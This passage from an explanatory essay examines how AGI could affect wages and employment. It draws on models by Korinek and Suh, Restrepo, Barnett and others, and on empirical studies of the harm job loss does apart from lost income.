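The example so far holds the number of machines fixed, but higher returns on machines encourage people to build more. If the economy triples its machines to 900 while they can do 75 percent of tasks, output doubles to 8.00 and the wage rises from 1.00 to 4.00. The threshold also rises to 90 percent. Korinek and Suh therefore describe a race between automation, which eventually pushes wages down, and investment, which pushes them up as long as some tasks still need people. At full automation, investment no longer raises wages. With 900 machines that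 can do every task, output is 10.00 but the wage is back to 1.00.

The result of the race depends on how many very hard tasks there are. Suppose there is no hardest task, and the share of tasks that only people can do shrinks by a fixed percentage each year without ever reaching zero. With the values Korinek and Suh use in their simulations, capital can grow by about 18 percent a year in the long run. Their formulas then give three outcomes:

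- If the human-only share shrinks by up to 9 percent a year, wages grow at twice that rate. Faster automation is good for workers.
- Between 9 and 18 percent, wages still grow, but faster automation now slows them down. At 12 percent a year, for example, they grow by 12 percent.
- Above 18 percent, investment can't keep up and wages collapse, even though some tasks always remain for people.

As machines improve, the share of tasks that only people can do shrinks more slowly if more of the tasks are very hard. But the human brain has finite computing power, so there may well be a hardest task that people can do. If so, machines would eventually be able to do it too, and Korinek and Suh show that wages would collapse by then, however much people saved.

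In *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy*, Edhan and Hellman (2026) point out that workers' savings help pay for automation, so automation that cuts wages too quickly could undermine its own funding. They define "breakaway" as the point at which the savings of those who own machines and AI are enough to pay for further automation. After that point, automation would be slowed less by falling wages because it would no longer need workers' savings.

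### Full automation in 20 years, or in 5

Korinek and Suh simulate four scenarios, each starting with machines doing 61 percent of tasks and workers receiving 66 percent of income. In the "business-as-usual" scenario, the share of tasks that only humans can do shrinks by 1 percent a year, and both output and wages grow by about 2 percent a year indefinitely, much as they did in rich countries over the past century.

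Two scenarios end in AGI, on timelines that Korinek and Suh took from the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton, who estimated in May 2023 that AGI might be 5 to 20 years away. If full automation takes 20 years, wages rise slightly at first and then collapse before machines can do everything. If it takes 5, wages collapse after about three years. In both cases, output eventually grows by 18 percent a year.

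In the fourth scenario, AI quickly automates a large group of tasks, such as most office work, but a long tail of hard tasks remains. Wages collapse early because there aren't yet enough machines to make human work scarce. By about year 9, investment has added enough machines for wages to start growing again. A wage collapse would therefore not prove that people had become permanently redundant.

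With Korinek and Suh's starting values, the wage falls 64 percent in the collapse, from about 1.40 to 0.50, though the size of the fall is easy to miss on the paper's logarithmic charts. Someone on $60,000 a year would end up with about $21,000, which is more than most of the world's workers earn today but would not support a family in many American cities. Someone earning $5 a day would end up with $1.80. The model has no subsistence wage, so "collapse" means losing the premium that scarce labour used to earn. Whether that amounts to economic redundancy depends on how much people earned before and what food and housing cost afterwards. The simulations are illustrations, and the 18 percent growth rate in particular comes directly from the values Korinek and Suh chose for productivity, saving and depreciation.

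Workers are all alike in Korinek and Suh's basic model, but an extension lets them differ in the hardest task they can do. Once machines can do everything a worker can, her wage falls to what a machine earns, while people who can still do harder tasks keep earning more. If there are always a few such people, average pay could look healthy even after most workers' wages have fallen to that level. Edhan and Hellman describe a related problem, in which total labour income shrinks because people fill fewer jobs, while average pay in the remaining jobs holds steady or rises.

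### Which side of the peak are we on?

Rich countries were probably still on the rising side of the curve just before the recent advances in AI. In *Resolving the automation paradox*, Autor and Kausik (2026) prove that in a competitive economy with constant returns to scale, where doubling every input doubles output, the labour share that gives workers the highest wage depends only on capital per worker. In the example with 300 machines, that share is 75 percent. If the labour share is above this best level, more automation would raise wages, even as workers received a smaller fraction of income.

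They estimate that the labour share was above this level in all twelve industrialised countries they examined. In the United States, a 1 percent fall in the labour share would have come with an average wage about 2.4 percent higher. They also attribute about 16 percent of US real wage growth between 1954 and 2019 to the falling labour share. But the peak could still be close, because their data end in 2019 for the United States and by 2021 for the other countries, and a slope estimated from small changes is weak evidence about the effect of a large jump in what machines can do.

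AI could also lower some workers' wages while raising others'. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the AI company Anthropic's research institute, models the US economy up to 2030. In its extreme scenario, AI does almost half of today's cognitive work by then, and the labour share falls from 60 to 45 percent. Wages in cognitive occupations end up 11.5 percent lower than they would have been without AI, while wages in all other occupations, such as construction, end up 34 percent higher. Nearly one in five cognitive workers is unemployed.

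The model leaves out rapid advances in robotics, so the gains outside offices depend on AI not learning physical work. Korinek and colleagues stop at 2030 largely for that reason, and they assign no probability to the scenario. The scenario still shows that AI could make a large group of workers much worse off while most economic measures looked excellent.

### A wage tied to the price of compute

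Restrepo focuses less on the peak than on where wages finally settle. He defines AGI as knowing how to do every kind of valuable work with a finite amount of compute. This includes physical work, which computers would do by controlling machines, and even a therapist's work, if enough compute can make up for the missing human touch. He also assumes that total compute keeps growing without limit. Automating everything would then be possible, but not necessarily worthwhile.

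Restrepo divides work into bottleneck work and supplementary work. Bottleneck work must expand for the economy to keep growing, because otherwise its value would rise without limit. Producing energy, feeding people and advancing science are probably examples. Supplementary work can stay at the same level without holding growth back. He suggests hospitality, design, crafts, judging and perhaps academic economics as examples.

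In Restrepo's model, AI eventually does all bottleneck work, though people may do some of it too. Suppose machines baked all the bread and people made all the wine, and both were bottlenecks. Bread production would grow with compute, but wine production would be limited to what the population could make. In *We Wont Be Missed*, the slides for his conference talk, Restrepo asks what good a world full of bread would be without wine. An extra bottle would eventually be worth so many loaves that it would make sense to move some compute into winemaking.

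Before AGI, compute and labour make each other more valuable, because each does work the other can't. Once compute can expand all bottleneck work, a person contributes only the compute she saves. If all work is bottleneck work, long-run output is:

*Y* = *A* × (*Q* + *H*)

Here *Q* is total compute, *H* is the compute needed to replicate all human workers, and *A* is the output from one unit of compute. Total output is now the output of labour plus the output of compute. If the compute that could replace a nurse rents for $15 an hour, no hospital will pay her more than $15, and competition between employers will keep her wage from falling much below that. Building a thousand times as many data centres would make the economy much larger, but her wage would still be $15.

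In the model, that $15 doesn't shrink to a few cents even though chips keep getting cheaper to make, because the rent on compute depends on what compute can produce, and there is always equally valuable work for an extra unit to do. Better algorithms don't necessarily lower the wage either. If algorithms became twice as efficient at everything, half as much compute would replace the nurse, but each unit would produce twice as much and rent for twice the price. Her wage would fall if algorithms improved more at nursing than at other work.

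Supplementary work may still be done only by people, but their wages would have to stay below the cost of replacing them, or firms would automate those jobs too. Lichtenberg (2026), in *A Yale economist says AGI won't automate most jobs*, presents this as Restrepo's prediction for most present-day work, but Restrepo calls it only an "intriguing possibility". Even if these jobs survived, their wages would not grow along with the economy.

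The labour share can be no higher than *H* / (*Q* + *H*). Restrepo cites estimates that one human brain performs between 10¹⁶ and 10¹⁸ operations a second. At 10¹⁷ each, 8 billion people add up to 8 × 10²⁶. If total compute reached 10³⁰, the labour share could be at most about 0.08 percent, and owners of compute would receive at least $1,250 for every dollar paid in wages. (Lichtenberg gives 10¹⁸ for all human brains combined, but that is the upper estimate for a single brain.)

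Restrepo nevertheless proves that total wages would be at least as high as in an economy with no compute. Suppose a representative 1 percent of workers moved to a zone without AI and produced things the old way. Each would produce output worth the old average wage, while the rest of the economy would lose output worth the new average wage for each worker who left. A competitive economy already arranges its workers and machines to produce as much as possible, so the move can't increase total output. The new average wage must therefore be at least as high as the old one. Some individuals could still earn less. For example, a surgeon who earned a lot because few people could do her job might lose most of her income.

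### Why the two models seem to disagree

Beyond the threshold, Korinek and Suh's economy is almost the same as Restrepo's. In both, output is productivity multiplied by the sum of machines and people, and the wage no longer depends on the number of machines. In the worked example, with 3 units of capital and 1 of labour, labour's share of output is 1/(3 + 1), or 25 percent. With 99 units of capital, labour's share would be 1 percent, and the wage would still be 1.00.

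The two results differ mostly because they compare the final wage with different baselines. Korinek and Suh use the high wages that people earn while their labour is scarce, and in the example the wage falls from 2.25 to 1.00. Restrepo uses wages in an economy without compute, which in the example is the first row of the table, where the wage is also 1.00. Workers therefore lose more than half of their peak wage but still earn exactly what they would without compute, which satisfies Restrepo's guarantee. In his own model, the final average wage can be higher than the average without compute because people specialise in the work that machines find most costly to copy, whereas Korinek and Suh assume that people and machines are equally good at every automated task.

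The guarantee is thus weaker than it sounds. If "compute" stands for everything that machines do, the wage floor is what people could earn without machines, which for most of history was not far above subsistence. In *Discussion*, the official comments on Restrepo's paper, Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025) note that he compares no automation with complete automation, and say it is unclear whether workers would gain by moving from today's partly automated economy to full automation. Korinek and Suh's simulations suggest that workers would lose.

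Wages can also fall sharply during Restrepo's transition. If compute is scarce, firms automate gradually and total wages rise throughout, though some groups' wages fall temporarily. If compute is plentiful and automation is limited by algorithms, firms automate each kind of work as soon as an algorithm can do it. Once algorithms can do every task that a group of workers can do, those workers' wages drop immediately to the cost of the compute that replaces them. Workers lose the same scarcity premium in Korinek and Suh's model, but here it happens to one group at a time.

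The assumptions matter more than the choice of model:

| What one assumes | Wage | Labour share |
|---|---|---|
| Machines can do everything, and technology then stands still | Falls from its peak, then stays flat | Tends to zero |
| Machines can do everything, and AI research keeps raising productivity | Falls from its peak, then grows more slowly than output | Tends to zero |
| Some essential work always needs people, and investment keeps pace | Keeps growing | Can stay well above zero |
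| Some essential work always needs people, but automation outruns investment | Falls, and recovers only if automation slows | Falls at least for a time |

Research done by AI helps workers because it raises productivity, and the final wage is proportional to productivity. In Korinek and Suh's model, automated research eventually makes output and wages explode. In Restrepo's model, growth is steadier. If compute grows by 20 percent a year and research raises productivity by 10 percent a year, output grows by about 30 percent a year and wages by about 10 percent. Workers would soon be far richer than today while receiving almost none of total output.

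Moravec's paradox is that reasoning is easier to automate than seeing and moving, which people do effortlessly. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (Bara, 2025) examines what this could mean for wages. If no amount of compute could automate some essential physical work, labour would keep a fixed share of income, 50 percent in Bara's example. If automating that work were possible but took a very large amount of compute, the share would last only until enough compute was available, which takes about 92 years with his rough numbers. A large compute requirement could therefore delay the fall in labour's share, possibly for several generations, but only a permanent limit would change wages in the long run.

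*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) also disputes Restrepo's title, arguing that people "will indeed be missed" because unchecked AI agents would produce work that looks useful but damages the economy. People would then have to set goals, verify results and take responsibility for them. This argument is persuasive for present systems, whose mistakes somebody has to catch. But Restrepo assumes that AI can do all valuable work, which would include checking. The objection holds only if AI never learns to check other AI reliably, or if people insist on doing the checking themselves.

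### What a long-run limit leaves open

The argument about the AI-free zone has drawn the most criticism. In the podcast episode *Will Super-Intelligence's Opportunity Costs Save Human Labor?*, the economists Benzell and Fradkin discuss whether people could rebuild the old economy beside the new one. Fradkin calls the idea "a ridiculous argument". Benzell doubts it because the zone would need wood, land and energy that AI might have put to other uses. Restrepo acknowledges that his proof fails if other scarce resources limit production, and Korinek and Suh find that a fixed supply of such resources worsens the outlook for wages.

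Benzell adds that investors might stop paying for anything that makes people productive, including their tools and training, because AI would offer a better return. Restrepo's model can't capture this because compute is its only form of capital. In their literature review, *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, Trammell and Korinek (2023) likewise conclude that full automation would reduce labour's share of income but could raise or lower wages, depending on returns to scale, natural resources and the direction of technical change.

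Thompson and colleagues also question the assumption of constant returns. As people get richer, they shift their spending towards health care, education and entertainment rather than simply buying more of everything, and they want some goods mainly because others can't have them. Both models also assume that workers receive their marginal product, but they might not if the owners of AI companies became powerful enough to change the rules on who gets what.

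Timing is a bigger problem in applying these results now. Restrepo assumes that compute will grow without limit and describes where wages eventually settle. Thompson and colleagues doubt that compute will keep growing at its past pace. Annual gains in microprocessor performance fell from 52 percent in 1994–2003 to 4 percent in 2015–2018, although the chips used for AI have kept improving for longer. However, better algorithms between 2014 and 2023 improved language models as much as a 22,000-fold increase in training compute would have.

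One of their reasons for expecting a delay is already out of date. In October 2025 they pointed out that the best AI score on ARC-AGI-2, a test of working out unfamiliar rules, was only 16 percent, compared with 62 percent for an average person. AI scores have since risen far above 16 percent. Their point that a machine must also be cheaper than a person has held up better.

Benzell and Fradkin made forecasts for a hundred years after AGI. Benzell thought it more than 90 percent likely that the labour share would have fallen very far, perhaps to between 5 and 20 percent, but less than 10 percent likely that it would be below 1 percent. He put the chance that average real wages would be higher than today at 70 percent, and Fradkin put it at 80 percent. These are informed guesses, and neither thought Restrepo's paper had changed their minds much.

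Even within the model, the date depends almost entirely on how fast compute grows. Restrepo puts the world's present capacity at about 10²¹ operations a second, so reaching 10³⁰ would require a billionfold increase. That would take 30 years if compute doubled every year, but just over a century if it grew by 22 percent a year, the rate Bara uses. The change could also come late and fast. If compute doubled every year and AI could already do all bottleneck work, the cap on labour's share would still be about 43 percent after 20 years, but below 0.1 percent after 30.

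## Would comparative advantage or a preference for human service keep people in paid work?

Comparative advantage would leave people something useful to do even if AI were better at everything, but it would not guarantee that the work paid enough to live on. Demand for human service would protect wages better, but it probably could not employ most of today's workers, and it depends on customers having the money to pay for it.

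### Why AI might leave work to people

In *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*, the economics blogger Noah Smith (2024) argues that people could keep well-paid work even if AI one day beats them at every task, because the supply of AI will always be limited. A venture capitalist who types faster than his secretary still hires the secretary, because each hour he spent typing would be an hour he couldn't spend making deals. The secretary has a comparative advantage in typing because he gives up less than the venture capitalist would by doing it.

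Compute limits AI as time limits the venture capitalist. In Smith's example, a unit of compute produces $1,000 of value in an hour as a doctor or $2,000 as an electrical engineer, while a human doctor produces $200. Although the AI is five times as productive as the human at medicine, each hour it spends there gives up $2,000 of engineering, so it makes sense to use the AI for engineering and leave medicine to the human doctor.

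Many of Smith's readers objected that compute will become too cheap for this to matter. He replies that a richer society keeps finding more valuable uses for it, which Restrepo's model also implies. Some recent evidence supports this. In June 2026 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel pointed out to the economists Alex Imas and Philip Trammell that an H100, an AI chip from 2022, cost more to rent than it had three years earlier, even though better chips had come out. But over the longer run computing has become much cheaper. Trammell described Moore's law, the steady improvement of computer chips, as the value of computation halving every 18 months.

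### How the wage can fall below subsistence

Suppose a human engineer in Smith's example produces $20 of value an hour. AI is then 100 times as productive as a person at engineering but only 5 times as productive at medicine, so people have a comparative advantage in medicine. As in Restrepo's model, a human doctor can't earn more than it would cost to replace her with compute. Her hourly wage is therefore at most a fifth of the hourly price of compute, and never more than the $200 her care is worth to patients.

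| Price of compute per hour | Who sees patients | Most a human doctor can earn per hour | Per eight-hour day |
|---|---|---|---|
| $2,000 | People | $200 | $1,600 |
| $500 | People and AI | $100 | $800 |
| $100 | People and AI | $20 | $160 |
| $15 | People and AI | $3 | $24 |

If the subsistence wage is $30 a day, as it was for the bakers, the doctor can no longer live on her work once compute costs less than $18.75 an hour. Yet her comparative advantage is the same in every row. Even at $15 she gains from trade, because an hour of medicine buys her 20 times as much engineering as she could do in that hour herself, but she can't earn enough to buy the food she needs.

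The central objection in Barnett (2025), *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, is that the theory of comparative advantage shows that both sides gain by specialising and trading, but not that the weaker side gains enough to live on. *Organizing Intelligence* (2026) gives a milder example, in which AI matches the average person both at specialist work and at coordinating others. Specialists' wages fall by 30 percent and coordinators' by 46 percent, but employment doesn't fall.

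The price of compute depends partly on whether there is enough work for it to do. Garicano (2025), in *The Economics of Superabundant AI*, finds that people would be displaced from work, as horses were, only if AI could work without human help, there were more compute than worthwhile problems to use it on, and preparing new problems cost too much. Preparation includes specifying the job, supplying the data and checking the result. Suppose AI's work on a typical problem is worth $80. If preparation costs $50, firms keep preparing problems until all the compute is in use, and compute earns the remaining $30. If preparation costs $90, firms stop preparing problems, some compute stands idle and the price of compute falls to zero. People who know less than the AI then lose their jobs.

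Garicano's model supports Smith's claim that more capable AI need not make compute worthless. But in the favourable case, the model guarantees only that wages stay above zero, so they could still be as little as $3 an hour.

### Why land and energy matter

In the table, the cost of living stays at $30 a day. If AI made food and housing cheaper as fast as it cut the doctor's pay, she would be no worse off. Barnett argues that prices can't keep pace with falling pay indefinitely, because people and machines both need land and energy, and investment can't create much more of either.

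His argument uses a production function, a formula that relates output to the inputs that produce it. With round numbers chosen for illustration:

*Y* = *A* × *L*⁰·⁵ × *K*⁰·³ × *W*⁰·²

Here *Y* is output, *A* is productivity, *L* is labour by people and AI together, *K* is other capital such as factories and roads, and *W* is land. The wage is again the marginal product of labour:

*w* = 0.5 × *A* × *K*⁰·³ × *W*⁰·² / *L*⁰·⁵

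If labour and capital both grow tenfold while land stays fixed, output grows 6.3-fold but the wage falls to 63 percent of its former level. Productivity would have to rise by 58 percent to restore the wage. If AI labour grew tenfold before any new factories or roads could be built, the wage would fall to 32 percent.

The wage falls further when measured in land. Landowners receive a constant fifth of output in this formula, so rents rise 6.3-fold and a day's pay rents only a tenth as much land as before. Higher productivity doesn't change that, because it raises wages and rents in the same proportion. Workers might afford plenty of gadgets and still struggle to pay for a home with a garden. Food would become affordable again only if farmers could grow much more on each hectare.

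Barnett thinks wages could well rise for many years after AGI, because AI would also speed up invention. But productivity can't grow forever. Even growth of 1 percent a year would multiply it by about 10¹²⁹ over 30,000 years, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Once progress slows, adding more machines lowers wages. In poor farming societies, wages stopped falling at human subsistence, because hunger reduced the number of workers. With AGI, wages could fall to the cost of running a machine.

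The argument is weaker for the near future. Each exponent in this kind of formula equals the share of income that goes to that input, and Trammell notes in a post on full automation that natural resources currently receive a relatively small share. If land's exponent were 0.05 instead of 0.2, the tenfold expansion would lower the wage by only 11 percent. But land's share might grow if AI companies wanted a lot of land and had no substitute for it.

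In January 2025 Barnett guessed that there was a 1 in 3 chance of wages falling below subsistence within 20 years, and a 2 in 3 chance within 100. These estimates weren't calculated from the formula. They already allow for laws that protect human workers and for customers who prefer people. They cover only wages, and Barnett expects that people could live comfortably on other income.

Smith largely agrees about energy. Only AI uses compute, but people and AI both use energy, so AI's owners could bid up the price of energy until others couldn't afford fuel or food. He doubts this will happen, because chip factories are so expensive that their cost would probably limit AI before energy did, and because most governments would step in. When he reposted *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI* in 2026, he said it could be read as a case for limiting the land and energy that data centres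 use. His optimism therefore depends not only on comparative advantage but also on a bottleneck in making chips or on government action.

### Are people like horses?

American farms had about 26 million horses and mules in 1915 and about 3 million in 1960, by the Department of Agriculture's count. Horses must have had a comparative advantage in something throughout, but their numbers still fell. Smith points out that feed was getting cheaper. But stables took up urban land and horses took up people's time, and once engines were available, owners had better uses for both.

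The economics writer Maxwell Tabarrok argues that people, unlike horses, can use new technology, own the machines and choose what to buy.

The first difference has mattered a great deal. Farmers could learn to drive tractors but horses couldn't, so tractors made farmers more productive and horses unnecessary. The difference matters less once tractors drive themselves. Benzell's worry about investment in people's tools applies here too, and Trammell shows how it could lower wages. In his example, an economy can produce things with machines alone or with machines and people together. As machines working alone become more productive, investors move their money there. This leaves people with fewer tools, and their wages fall towards zero unless the remaining tools improve quickly enough.

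Owning machines protects people's incomes but not their jobs, because investment income can replace wages but gives employers no reason to hire the owner. Many people also own very little, so ownership would do little to protect their incomes.

Tabarrok adds that low-skilled workers have already faced an influx of more capable competitors. Over the past three centuries, population growth, cities and better transport brought millions of these competitors into the same labour markets, and low-skilled workers' incomes rose. But those competitors also needed food and housing, and each took about twenty years to raise. A company can copy an AI system in minutes and may be able to run it for less than a person's food costs. Tabarrok accepts that high wages are not guaranteed.

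For jobs, the most important difference between people and horses is that people are customers. They influence what the economy produces and can choose to spend their money on one another's services.

### Work that people want a person to do

Some work loses much of its value if a machine does it. Chess programs have been stronger than the best players for decades, yet people still pay to watch Magnus Carlsen. A grieving family may want a priest who is mortal too. Defendants may want a human judge, and voters may want a human legislature, even if software would be more consistent. Korinek and Suh call jobs that people reserve for humans, even though machines could do them, "nostalgic jobs".

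Their simplified equations suggest that even a small number of these jobs could raise wages a lot. Suppose there are 99 machines for every worker. If machines can do every task, output is 100 and the wage is 1. If society keeps 10 percent of tasks for people, output falls to 55, but the wage rises to about 30 and workers receive 55 percent of all income. This assumes that customers can't easily replace human work with something else they like as much, and economists disagree about whether that is true.

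In *What will be scarce?*, Imas expects demand to grow for what he calls the relational sector, where a human's involvement is part of what the customer is buying. This sector includes teaching, nursing, therapy, hospitality and the arts. Starbucks, for example, automated more of its work to save money, then decided this was a mistake and hired more baristas. The richest fifth of American households spend about 4.3 times as much as the poorest fifth overall, but the gap is wider for restaurants, entertainment and education. Imas infers that people will buy more human service as AI makes them richer.

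He also ran an experiment with Graelin Mandel in which people bid for art prints. Being the only copy added 44 percent to the value of a print made by a human, but 21 percent to one generated by AI. So buyers care who made a picture. But art is probably the most favourable case for human work, and the result doesn't show how much extra anyone would pay for a human accountant. Imas told Patel that economists lack the data to say which jobs are relational, since they would need to ask customers what they would pay with and without a person in each role.

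Trammell takes the possibility seriously but argues against it in Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (2026). He imagines consumers who can get up to ten units of satisfaction from machine-made goods but at most one from human services. Suppose each person gets one unit of human service, and prices reflect how much people want a little more of each thing. Human services then account for 12 percent of spending when each person has two units of machine-made goods, 52 percent with five units, and 99 percent with ten. The share rises because people have so many machine-made goods that another one is worth almost nothing to them, even though they enjoy human services no more than before.

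Trammell doubts that people will eventually have enough goods and spend the rest of their money on human services, because inventors keep coming up with new things to buy. An economist in medieval Mongolia might have predicted that people would eventually have enough horses, yogurt and yurts and would spend everything else on singers. Their descendants bought cars and smartphones instead. Arts, entertainment and recreation now make up 1.1 percent of the US economy, and wages in that sector make up less than 0.6 percent.

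Human services also take up the customer's time. Many people already prefer a driverless taxi, and Trammell expects that rich people with this preference would turn down a human driver even if the ride were free. As machine-made entertainment improves, spending an evening at the theatre means giving up something better.

Imas replies that labour's share of income may well fall. He claims only that human services will remain a substantial part of the economy, and points out that the relational sector is much larger than the arts and employs nearly 50 million people in the United States. That is a fair reply to the example of the singers, but the number doesn't show that people prefer human service. Schools and hospitals employ so many people mainly because no machine has been able to do the work. Nobody will know how many parents would insist on a human teacher until parents can choose an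 equally good artificial one for much less money.

### Checking what AI produces

People might also keep jobs because someone has to check AI's work and be accountable for its mistakes. Radiology is one example. Geoffrey Hinton said in 2016 that people should stop training radiologists, and by 2017 AI models were outperforming them on some benchmarks. But Garicano reported in 2025 that demand for radiologists and their wages were at record highs, because real cases vary and hospitals need someone to be responsible. In his model, if every problem needs a person at some point, human time is the bottleneck and all income goes to workers, even when compute is free.

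*Some Simple Economics of AGI* extends this to the whole economy. Christian Catalini, Xiang Hui and Jane Wu argue that the cost of doing a task with AI is falling much faster than the cost of checking the result, which takes human time and experience.

Catalini and colleagues call this role precarious, for two reasons. People learn to spot mistakes by doing junior work, so a firm that automates its junior jobs stops producing the experts it will need later. And each time an expert corrects an AI, the correction becomes training data that helps automate the expert's job. AI could also do more of the checking itself. Catalini and colleagues warn that similar systems tend to miss the same errors, but a company under pressure to cut costs might accept that risk.

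Checking AI's work is unlikely to employ most people. If one engineer can check as many designs as fifty used to draw, all fifty will keep their jobs only if customers want fifty times as many designs. Catalini and colleagues suggest that some firms could shrink to a single director with many AI agents.

### How many jobs, and who would pay for them?

Roughly 160 million Americans have jobs, and 50 million of them, a little under a third, work in Imas's relational sector. If AI took over all other work, the sector would have to more than triple in size to employ all of today's workers.

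Even those 50 million jobs are only partly relational. Imas describes a doctor who fills in insurance forms, calls drug companies and spends only part of the day with patients. If AI took over three-quarters of the work in these jobs, the remaining work would amount to 12.5 million full-time jobs at today's level of demand. Demand would probably grow, since many people would like smaller classes or a nurse with time to talk. But it would have to grow about 13-fold to employ 160 million people full-time.

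Sport and entertainment would add fewer jobs than their popularity suggests, because millions of people can watch the same few stars. Trammell notes that a handful of top entertainers could keep labour's share of income up while typical wages became a tiny fraction of the economy. Laws could reserve more work for people, as licensing rules already do in medicine and law. But governments can repeal such rules, and would be under pressure to if automated services elsewhere were much cheaper.

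Somebody also has to pay for this work. Patel argues that human services can't form a closed economy, because the people who provide them also buy machine-made goods. If everyone spent 30 percent of their income on human services, workers would spend $30 of every $100 they earned on one another, and the other $70 would have to come from the owners of the machines or from the government. If one person in a hundred owned all the machines, each owner would have to pay the wages of about 69 of the other 99. A rich family might want a cook, a tutor and a tennis coach, but it is harder to see what sixty employees would do, especially if each took up some of the family's time.

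Wider ownership of machines would make it easier to keep people in paid work. If everyone received income from machines, people could afford to pay one another for teaching, coaching and cooking, although fewer of them would need these jobs to live.

Workers' prospects are worse in countries that own few machines. Imas says his argument works best for rich countries, where rising incomes can pay for more human service, and he worries about countries that have built their economies on exporting manufactured goods. Someone in California may pay extra for a human hairdresser, but a textile worker in Bangladesh is too far away to do that job.

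## How much harm does losing work do, apart from losing income?

Losing a job can shorten a person's life and often damages mental health, but much of this harm seems to come from losing pay. The harm from losing the work itself is harder to measure. It can be serious for people who are expected to work, but seems slight for those with an accepted reason not to, such as pensioners.

The distinction between losing work and losing income matters because economically redundant people could be poor or well off. If other income fully replaced their wages, only the harm from losing the work itself would remain.

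### Deaths after mass layoffs

The best-known evidence that job loss kills people comes from Pennsylvania during the collapse of its steel industry. In *Job Displacement and Mortality* (2009), Sullivan and von Wachter followed 21,573 men who had worked for the same main employer from 1974 to 1979. They counted 7,256 of these men as displaced because, between 1980 and 1986, the men left firms that had shrunk by at least 30 percent from their peak. They then used Social Security records to see who had died by 2006.

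Men who lost their jobs died at 1.5 to 2 times the expected rate in the following year. Twenty years later, their annual death rate was still 10 to 15 percent higher than expected. If that increase lasted for the rest of his life, a man who lost his job at 40 would lose 1 to 1.5 years of life expectancy.

Firms might have laid off their least healthy workers, which would produce the same pattern. To check, Sullivan and von Wachter compared everyone at the shrinking firms, including those who kept their jobs, with everyone at stable firms. The effect was about as large, so job loss probably did cause the deaths.

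It is less clear that losing work, rather than losing income, caused the extra deaths. Most of the men found other jobs, but at lower pay. Their earnings were about 40 percent below the expected level just after the layoff and still about 15 percent below it 11 years later. Across the sample, men who earned 10 percent less had death rates about 5 percent higher. On that basis, lower earnings could account for 50 to 75 percent of the long-run increase in deaths, and less stable earnings for about another fifth. Sullivan and von Wachter don't claim that these links are causal, but if they are, other factors explain little of the long-run increase. The early spike in deaths could reflect stress, the sudden drop in income or, in the United States, lost health insurance.

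Men who lost their jobs after 60, when many could soon draw a pension, had almost no long-run increase in mortality. European results are mixed. Sullivan and von Wachter cite a Swedish study that found extra deaths for up to four years and a Finnish one that found none. In the Netherlands, *Job loss, firm-level heterogeneity and mortality* found that firm closures caused six extra deaths per 1,000 older men within five years.

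### A village without work

Marienthal, an Austrian village of about 1,500 people, depended on a textile factory that closed in 1929. Jahoda, Lazarsfeld and Zeisel report in *Marienthal* that about two years later, three-quarters of the families were living on unemployment relief, which averaged about a quarter of normal wages.

The villagers had far more free time but did less with it. One man, asked to account for his day hour by hour, wrote "In the meantime midday comes around" for late morning. Library loans fell by 49 percent between 1929 and 1931, although the library had stopped charging. Subscriptions to the main Social Democratic newspaper fell by 60 percent despite a special rate for the unemployed. The researchers watched from a window and counted how often people stopped as they walked along the main street. Of 68 men, 39 stopped at least three times, compared with 3 of 32 women.

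The women had also lost factory jobs, but Jahoda and colleagues call them "merely unpaid", because running a household on so little money filled their days. They kept their sense of time. Many still wanted the factory back, and several said money was not the only reason.

About 23 percent of families were "unbroken", meaning they still made plans and looked for work. Another 70 percent were "resigned", keeping the house in order and looking after the children but expecting nothing from the future. The remaining 7 percent were in despair or apathetic. Lazarsfeld (1932), in *An unemployed village*, explained resignation as people coming to want less, which kept them from feeling the full force of their poverty. He expected a collapse if incomes kept falling.

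The Marienthal study can't separate the effects of losing work from those of poverty. The unbroken families averaged 34 schillings a month for each adult (counting children as fractions of an adult), and the apathetic ones averaged 19. The relief rules also enforced idleness, since a family could lose its payments for any paid work. One man lost his relief for earning a little by playing the mouth organ. The historian Clavey (2019) places the study within Marxist debates in interwar Austria about the future of the working class. This context may explain why the team paid such close attention to political apathy, but it hardly affects the library's records.

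Jahoda later argued that a job supplies five things besides pay. *Heterogeneities in the latent functions of employment* lists them as a shared purpose, status and identity, contact with people outside the family, regular activity, and a structure for the day and week. *Which theory is best?* describes a study by Ian Miles of unemployed men in Brighton, which found that men with more access to these things felt better. But depressed men may go out less, so the causation could run the other way.

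### Work or the same money

An experiment can separate work from income by giving some people a job and others the same money without one. Hussam, Kelley and colleagues did this in *The Psychosocial Value of Employment* (2022) with 745 Rohingya refugees in Bangladesh, where refugees have no legal right to formal jobs. They randomly assigned 149 camp blocks, each with five participants, to three groups for eight weeks.

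| Group | Blocks | Weekly payment | Task | Change in wellbeing relative to control group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 33 | 50 taka ($0.60) | A five-minute survey | – |
| Cash | 33 | 450 taka ($5.30) | The same survey | +0.06, not statistically significant |
| Work | 83 | About 450 taka | The survey and about three days' work | +0.21 |

The workers walked around their block four times a day and ticked pictures on a sheet to record what fifteen neighbours were doing. This took about two and a half hours per working day. The researchers told them the information would help aid organisations plan services.

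The wellbeing index combined seven measures, including depression, stress and self-worth. At the start, 78 percent of participants met the test's threshold for depression. By the end, workers were 10 percentage points less likely to meet it than the control group. They also reported fewer days of illness and did better on tests of memory and arithmetic. Depression fell by 0.24 standard deviations, compared with 0.15 in a year-long counselling programme for refugee mothers in the same camps.

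Participants given cash and those given work received almost the same amount of money, spent it in similar ways and met the interviewers every week, so the difference between the groups is good evidence that the work itself helped. Workers also felt worse the longer it had been since their last working day, which suggests that doing the work mattered more than having a job.

After the eight weeks, Hussam and colleagues offered the workers one more week. About 70 percent were willing to work it for no pay. About 55 percent still preferred the unpaid work when they could instead earn 200 taka, roughly the average participant's savings, for a short survey.

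The results fit only part of Jahoda's list. A calendar of working days had no effect on wellbeing, and the extra social contact was small. The clearest change was that workers felt more valuable to their families. Work improved this feeling more than cash did, almost entirely because of its effect on men. Men's sense of their place in the family rose with work and fell with cash, while women's rose with both.

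Hussam and colleagues call the study a proof of concept. The job was part-time, fairly pleasant and new, and the refugees, who could not leave the camps freely, had little else to do. Participants also knew about all three groups, so some in the cash group may have been disappointed not to get a job. Even so, the experiment makes it hard to argue that money alone replaces everything a job provides.

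### People who do well without jobs

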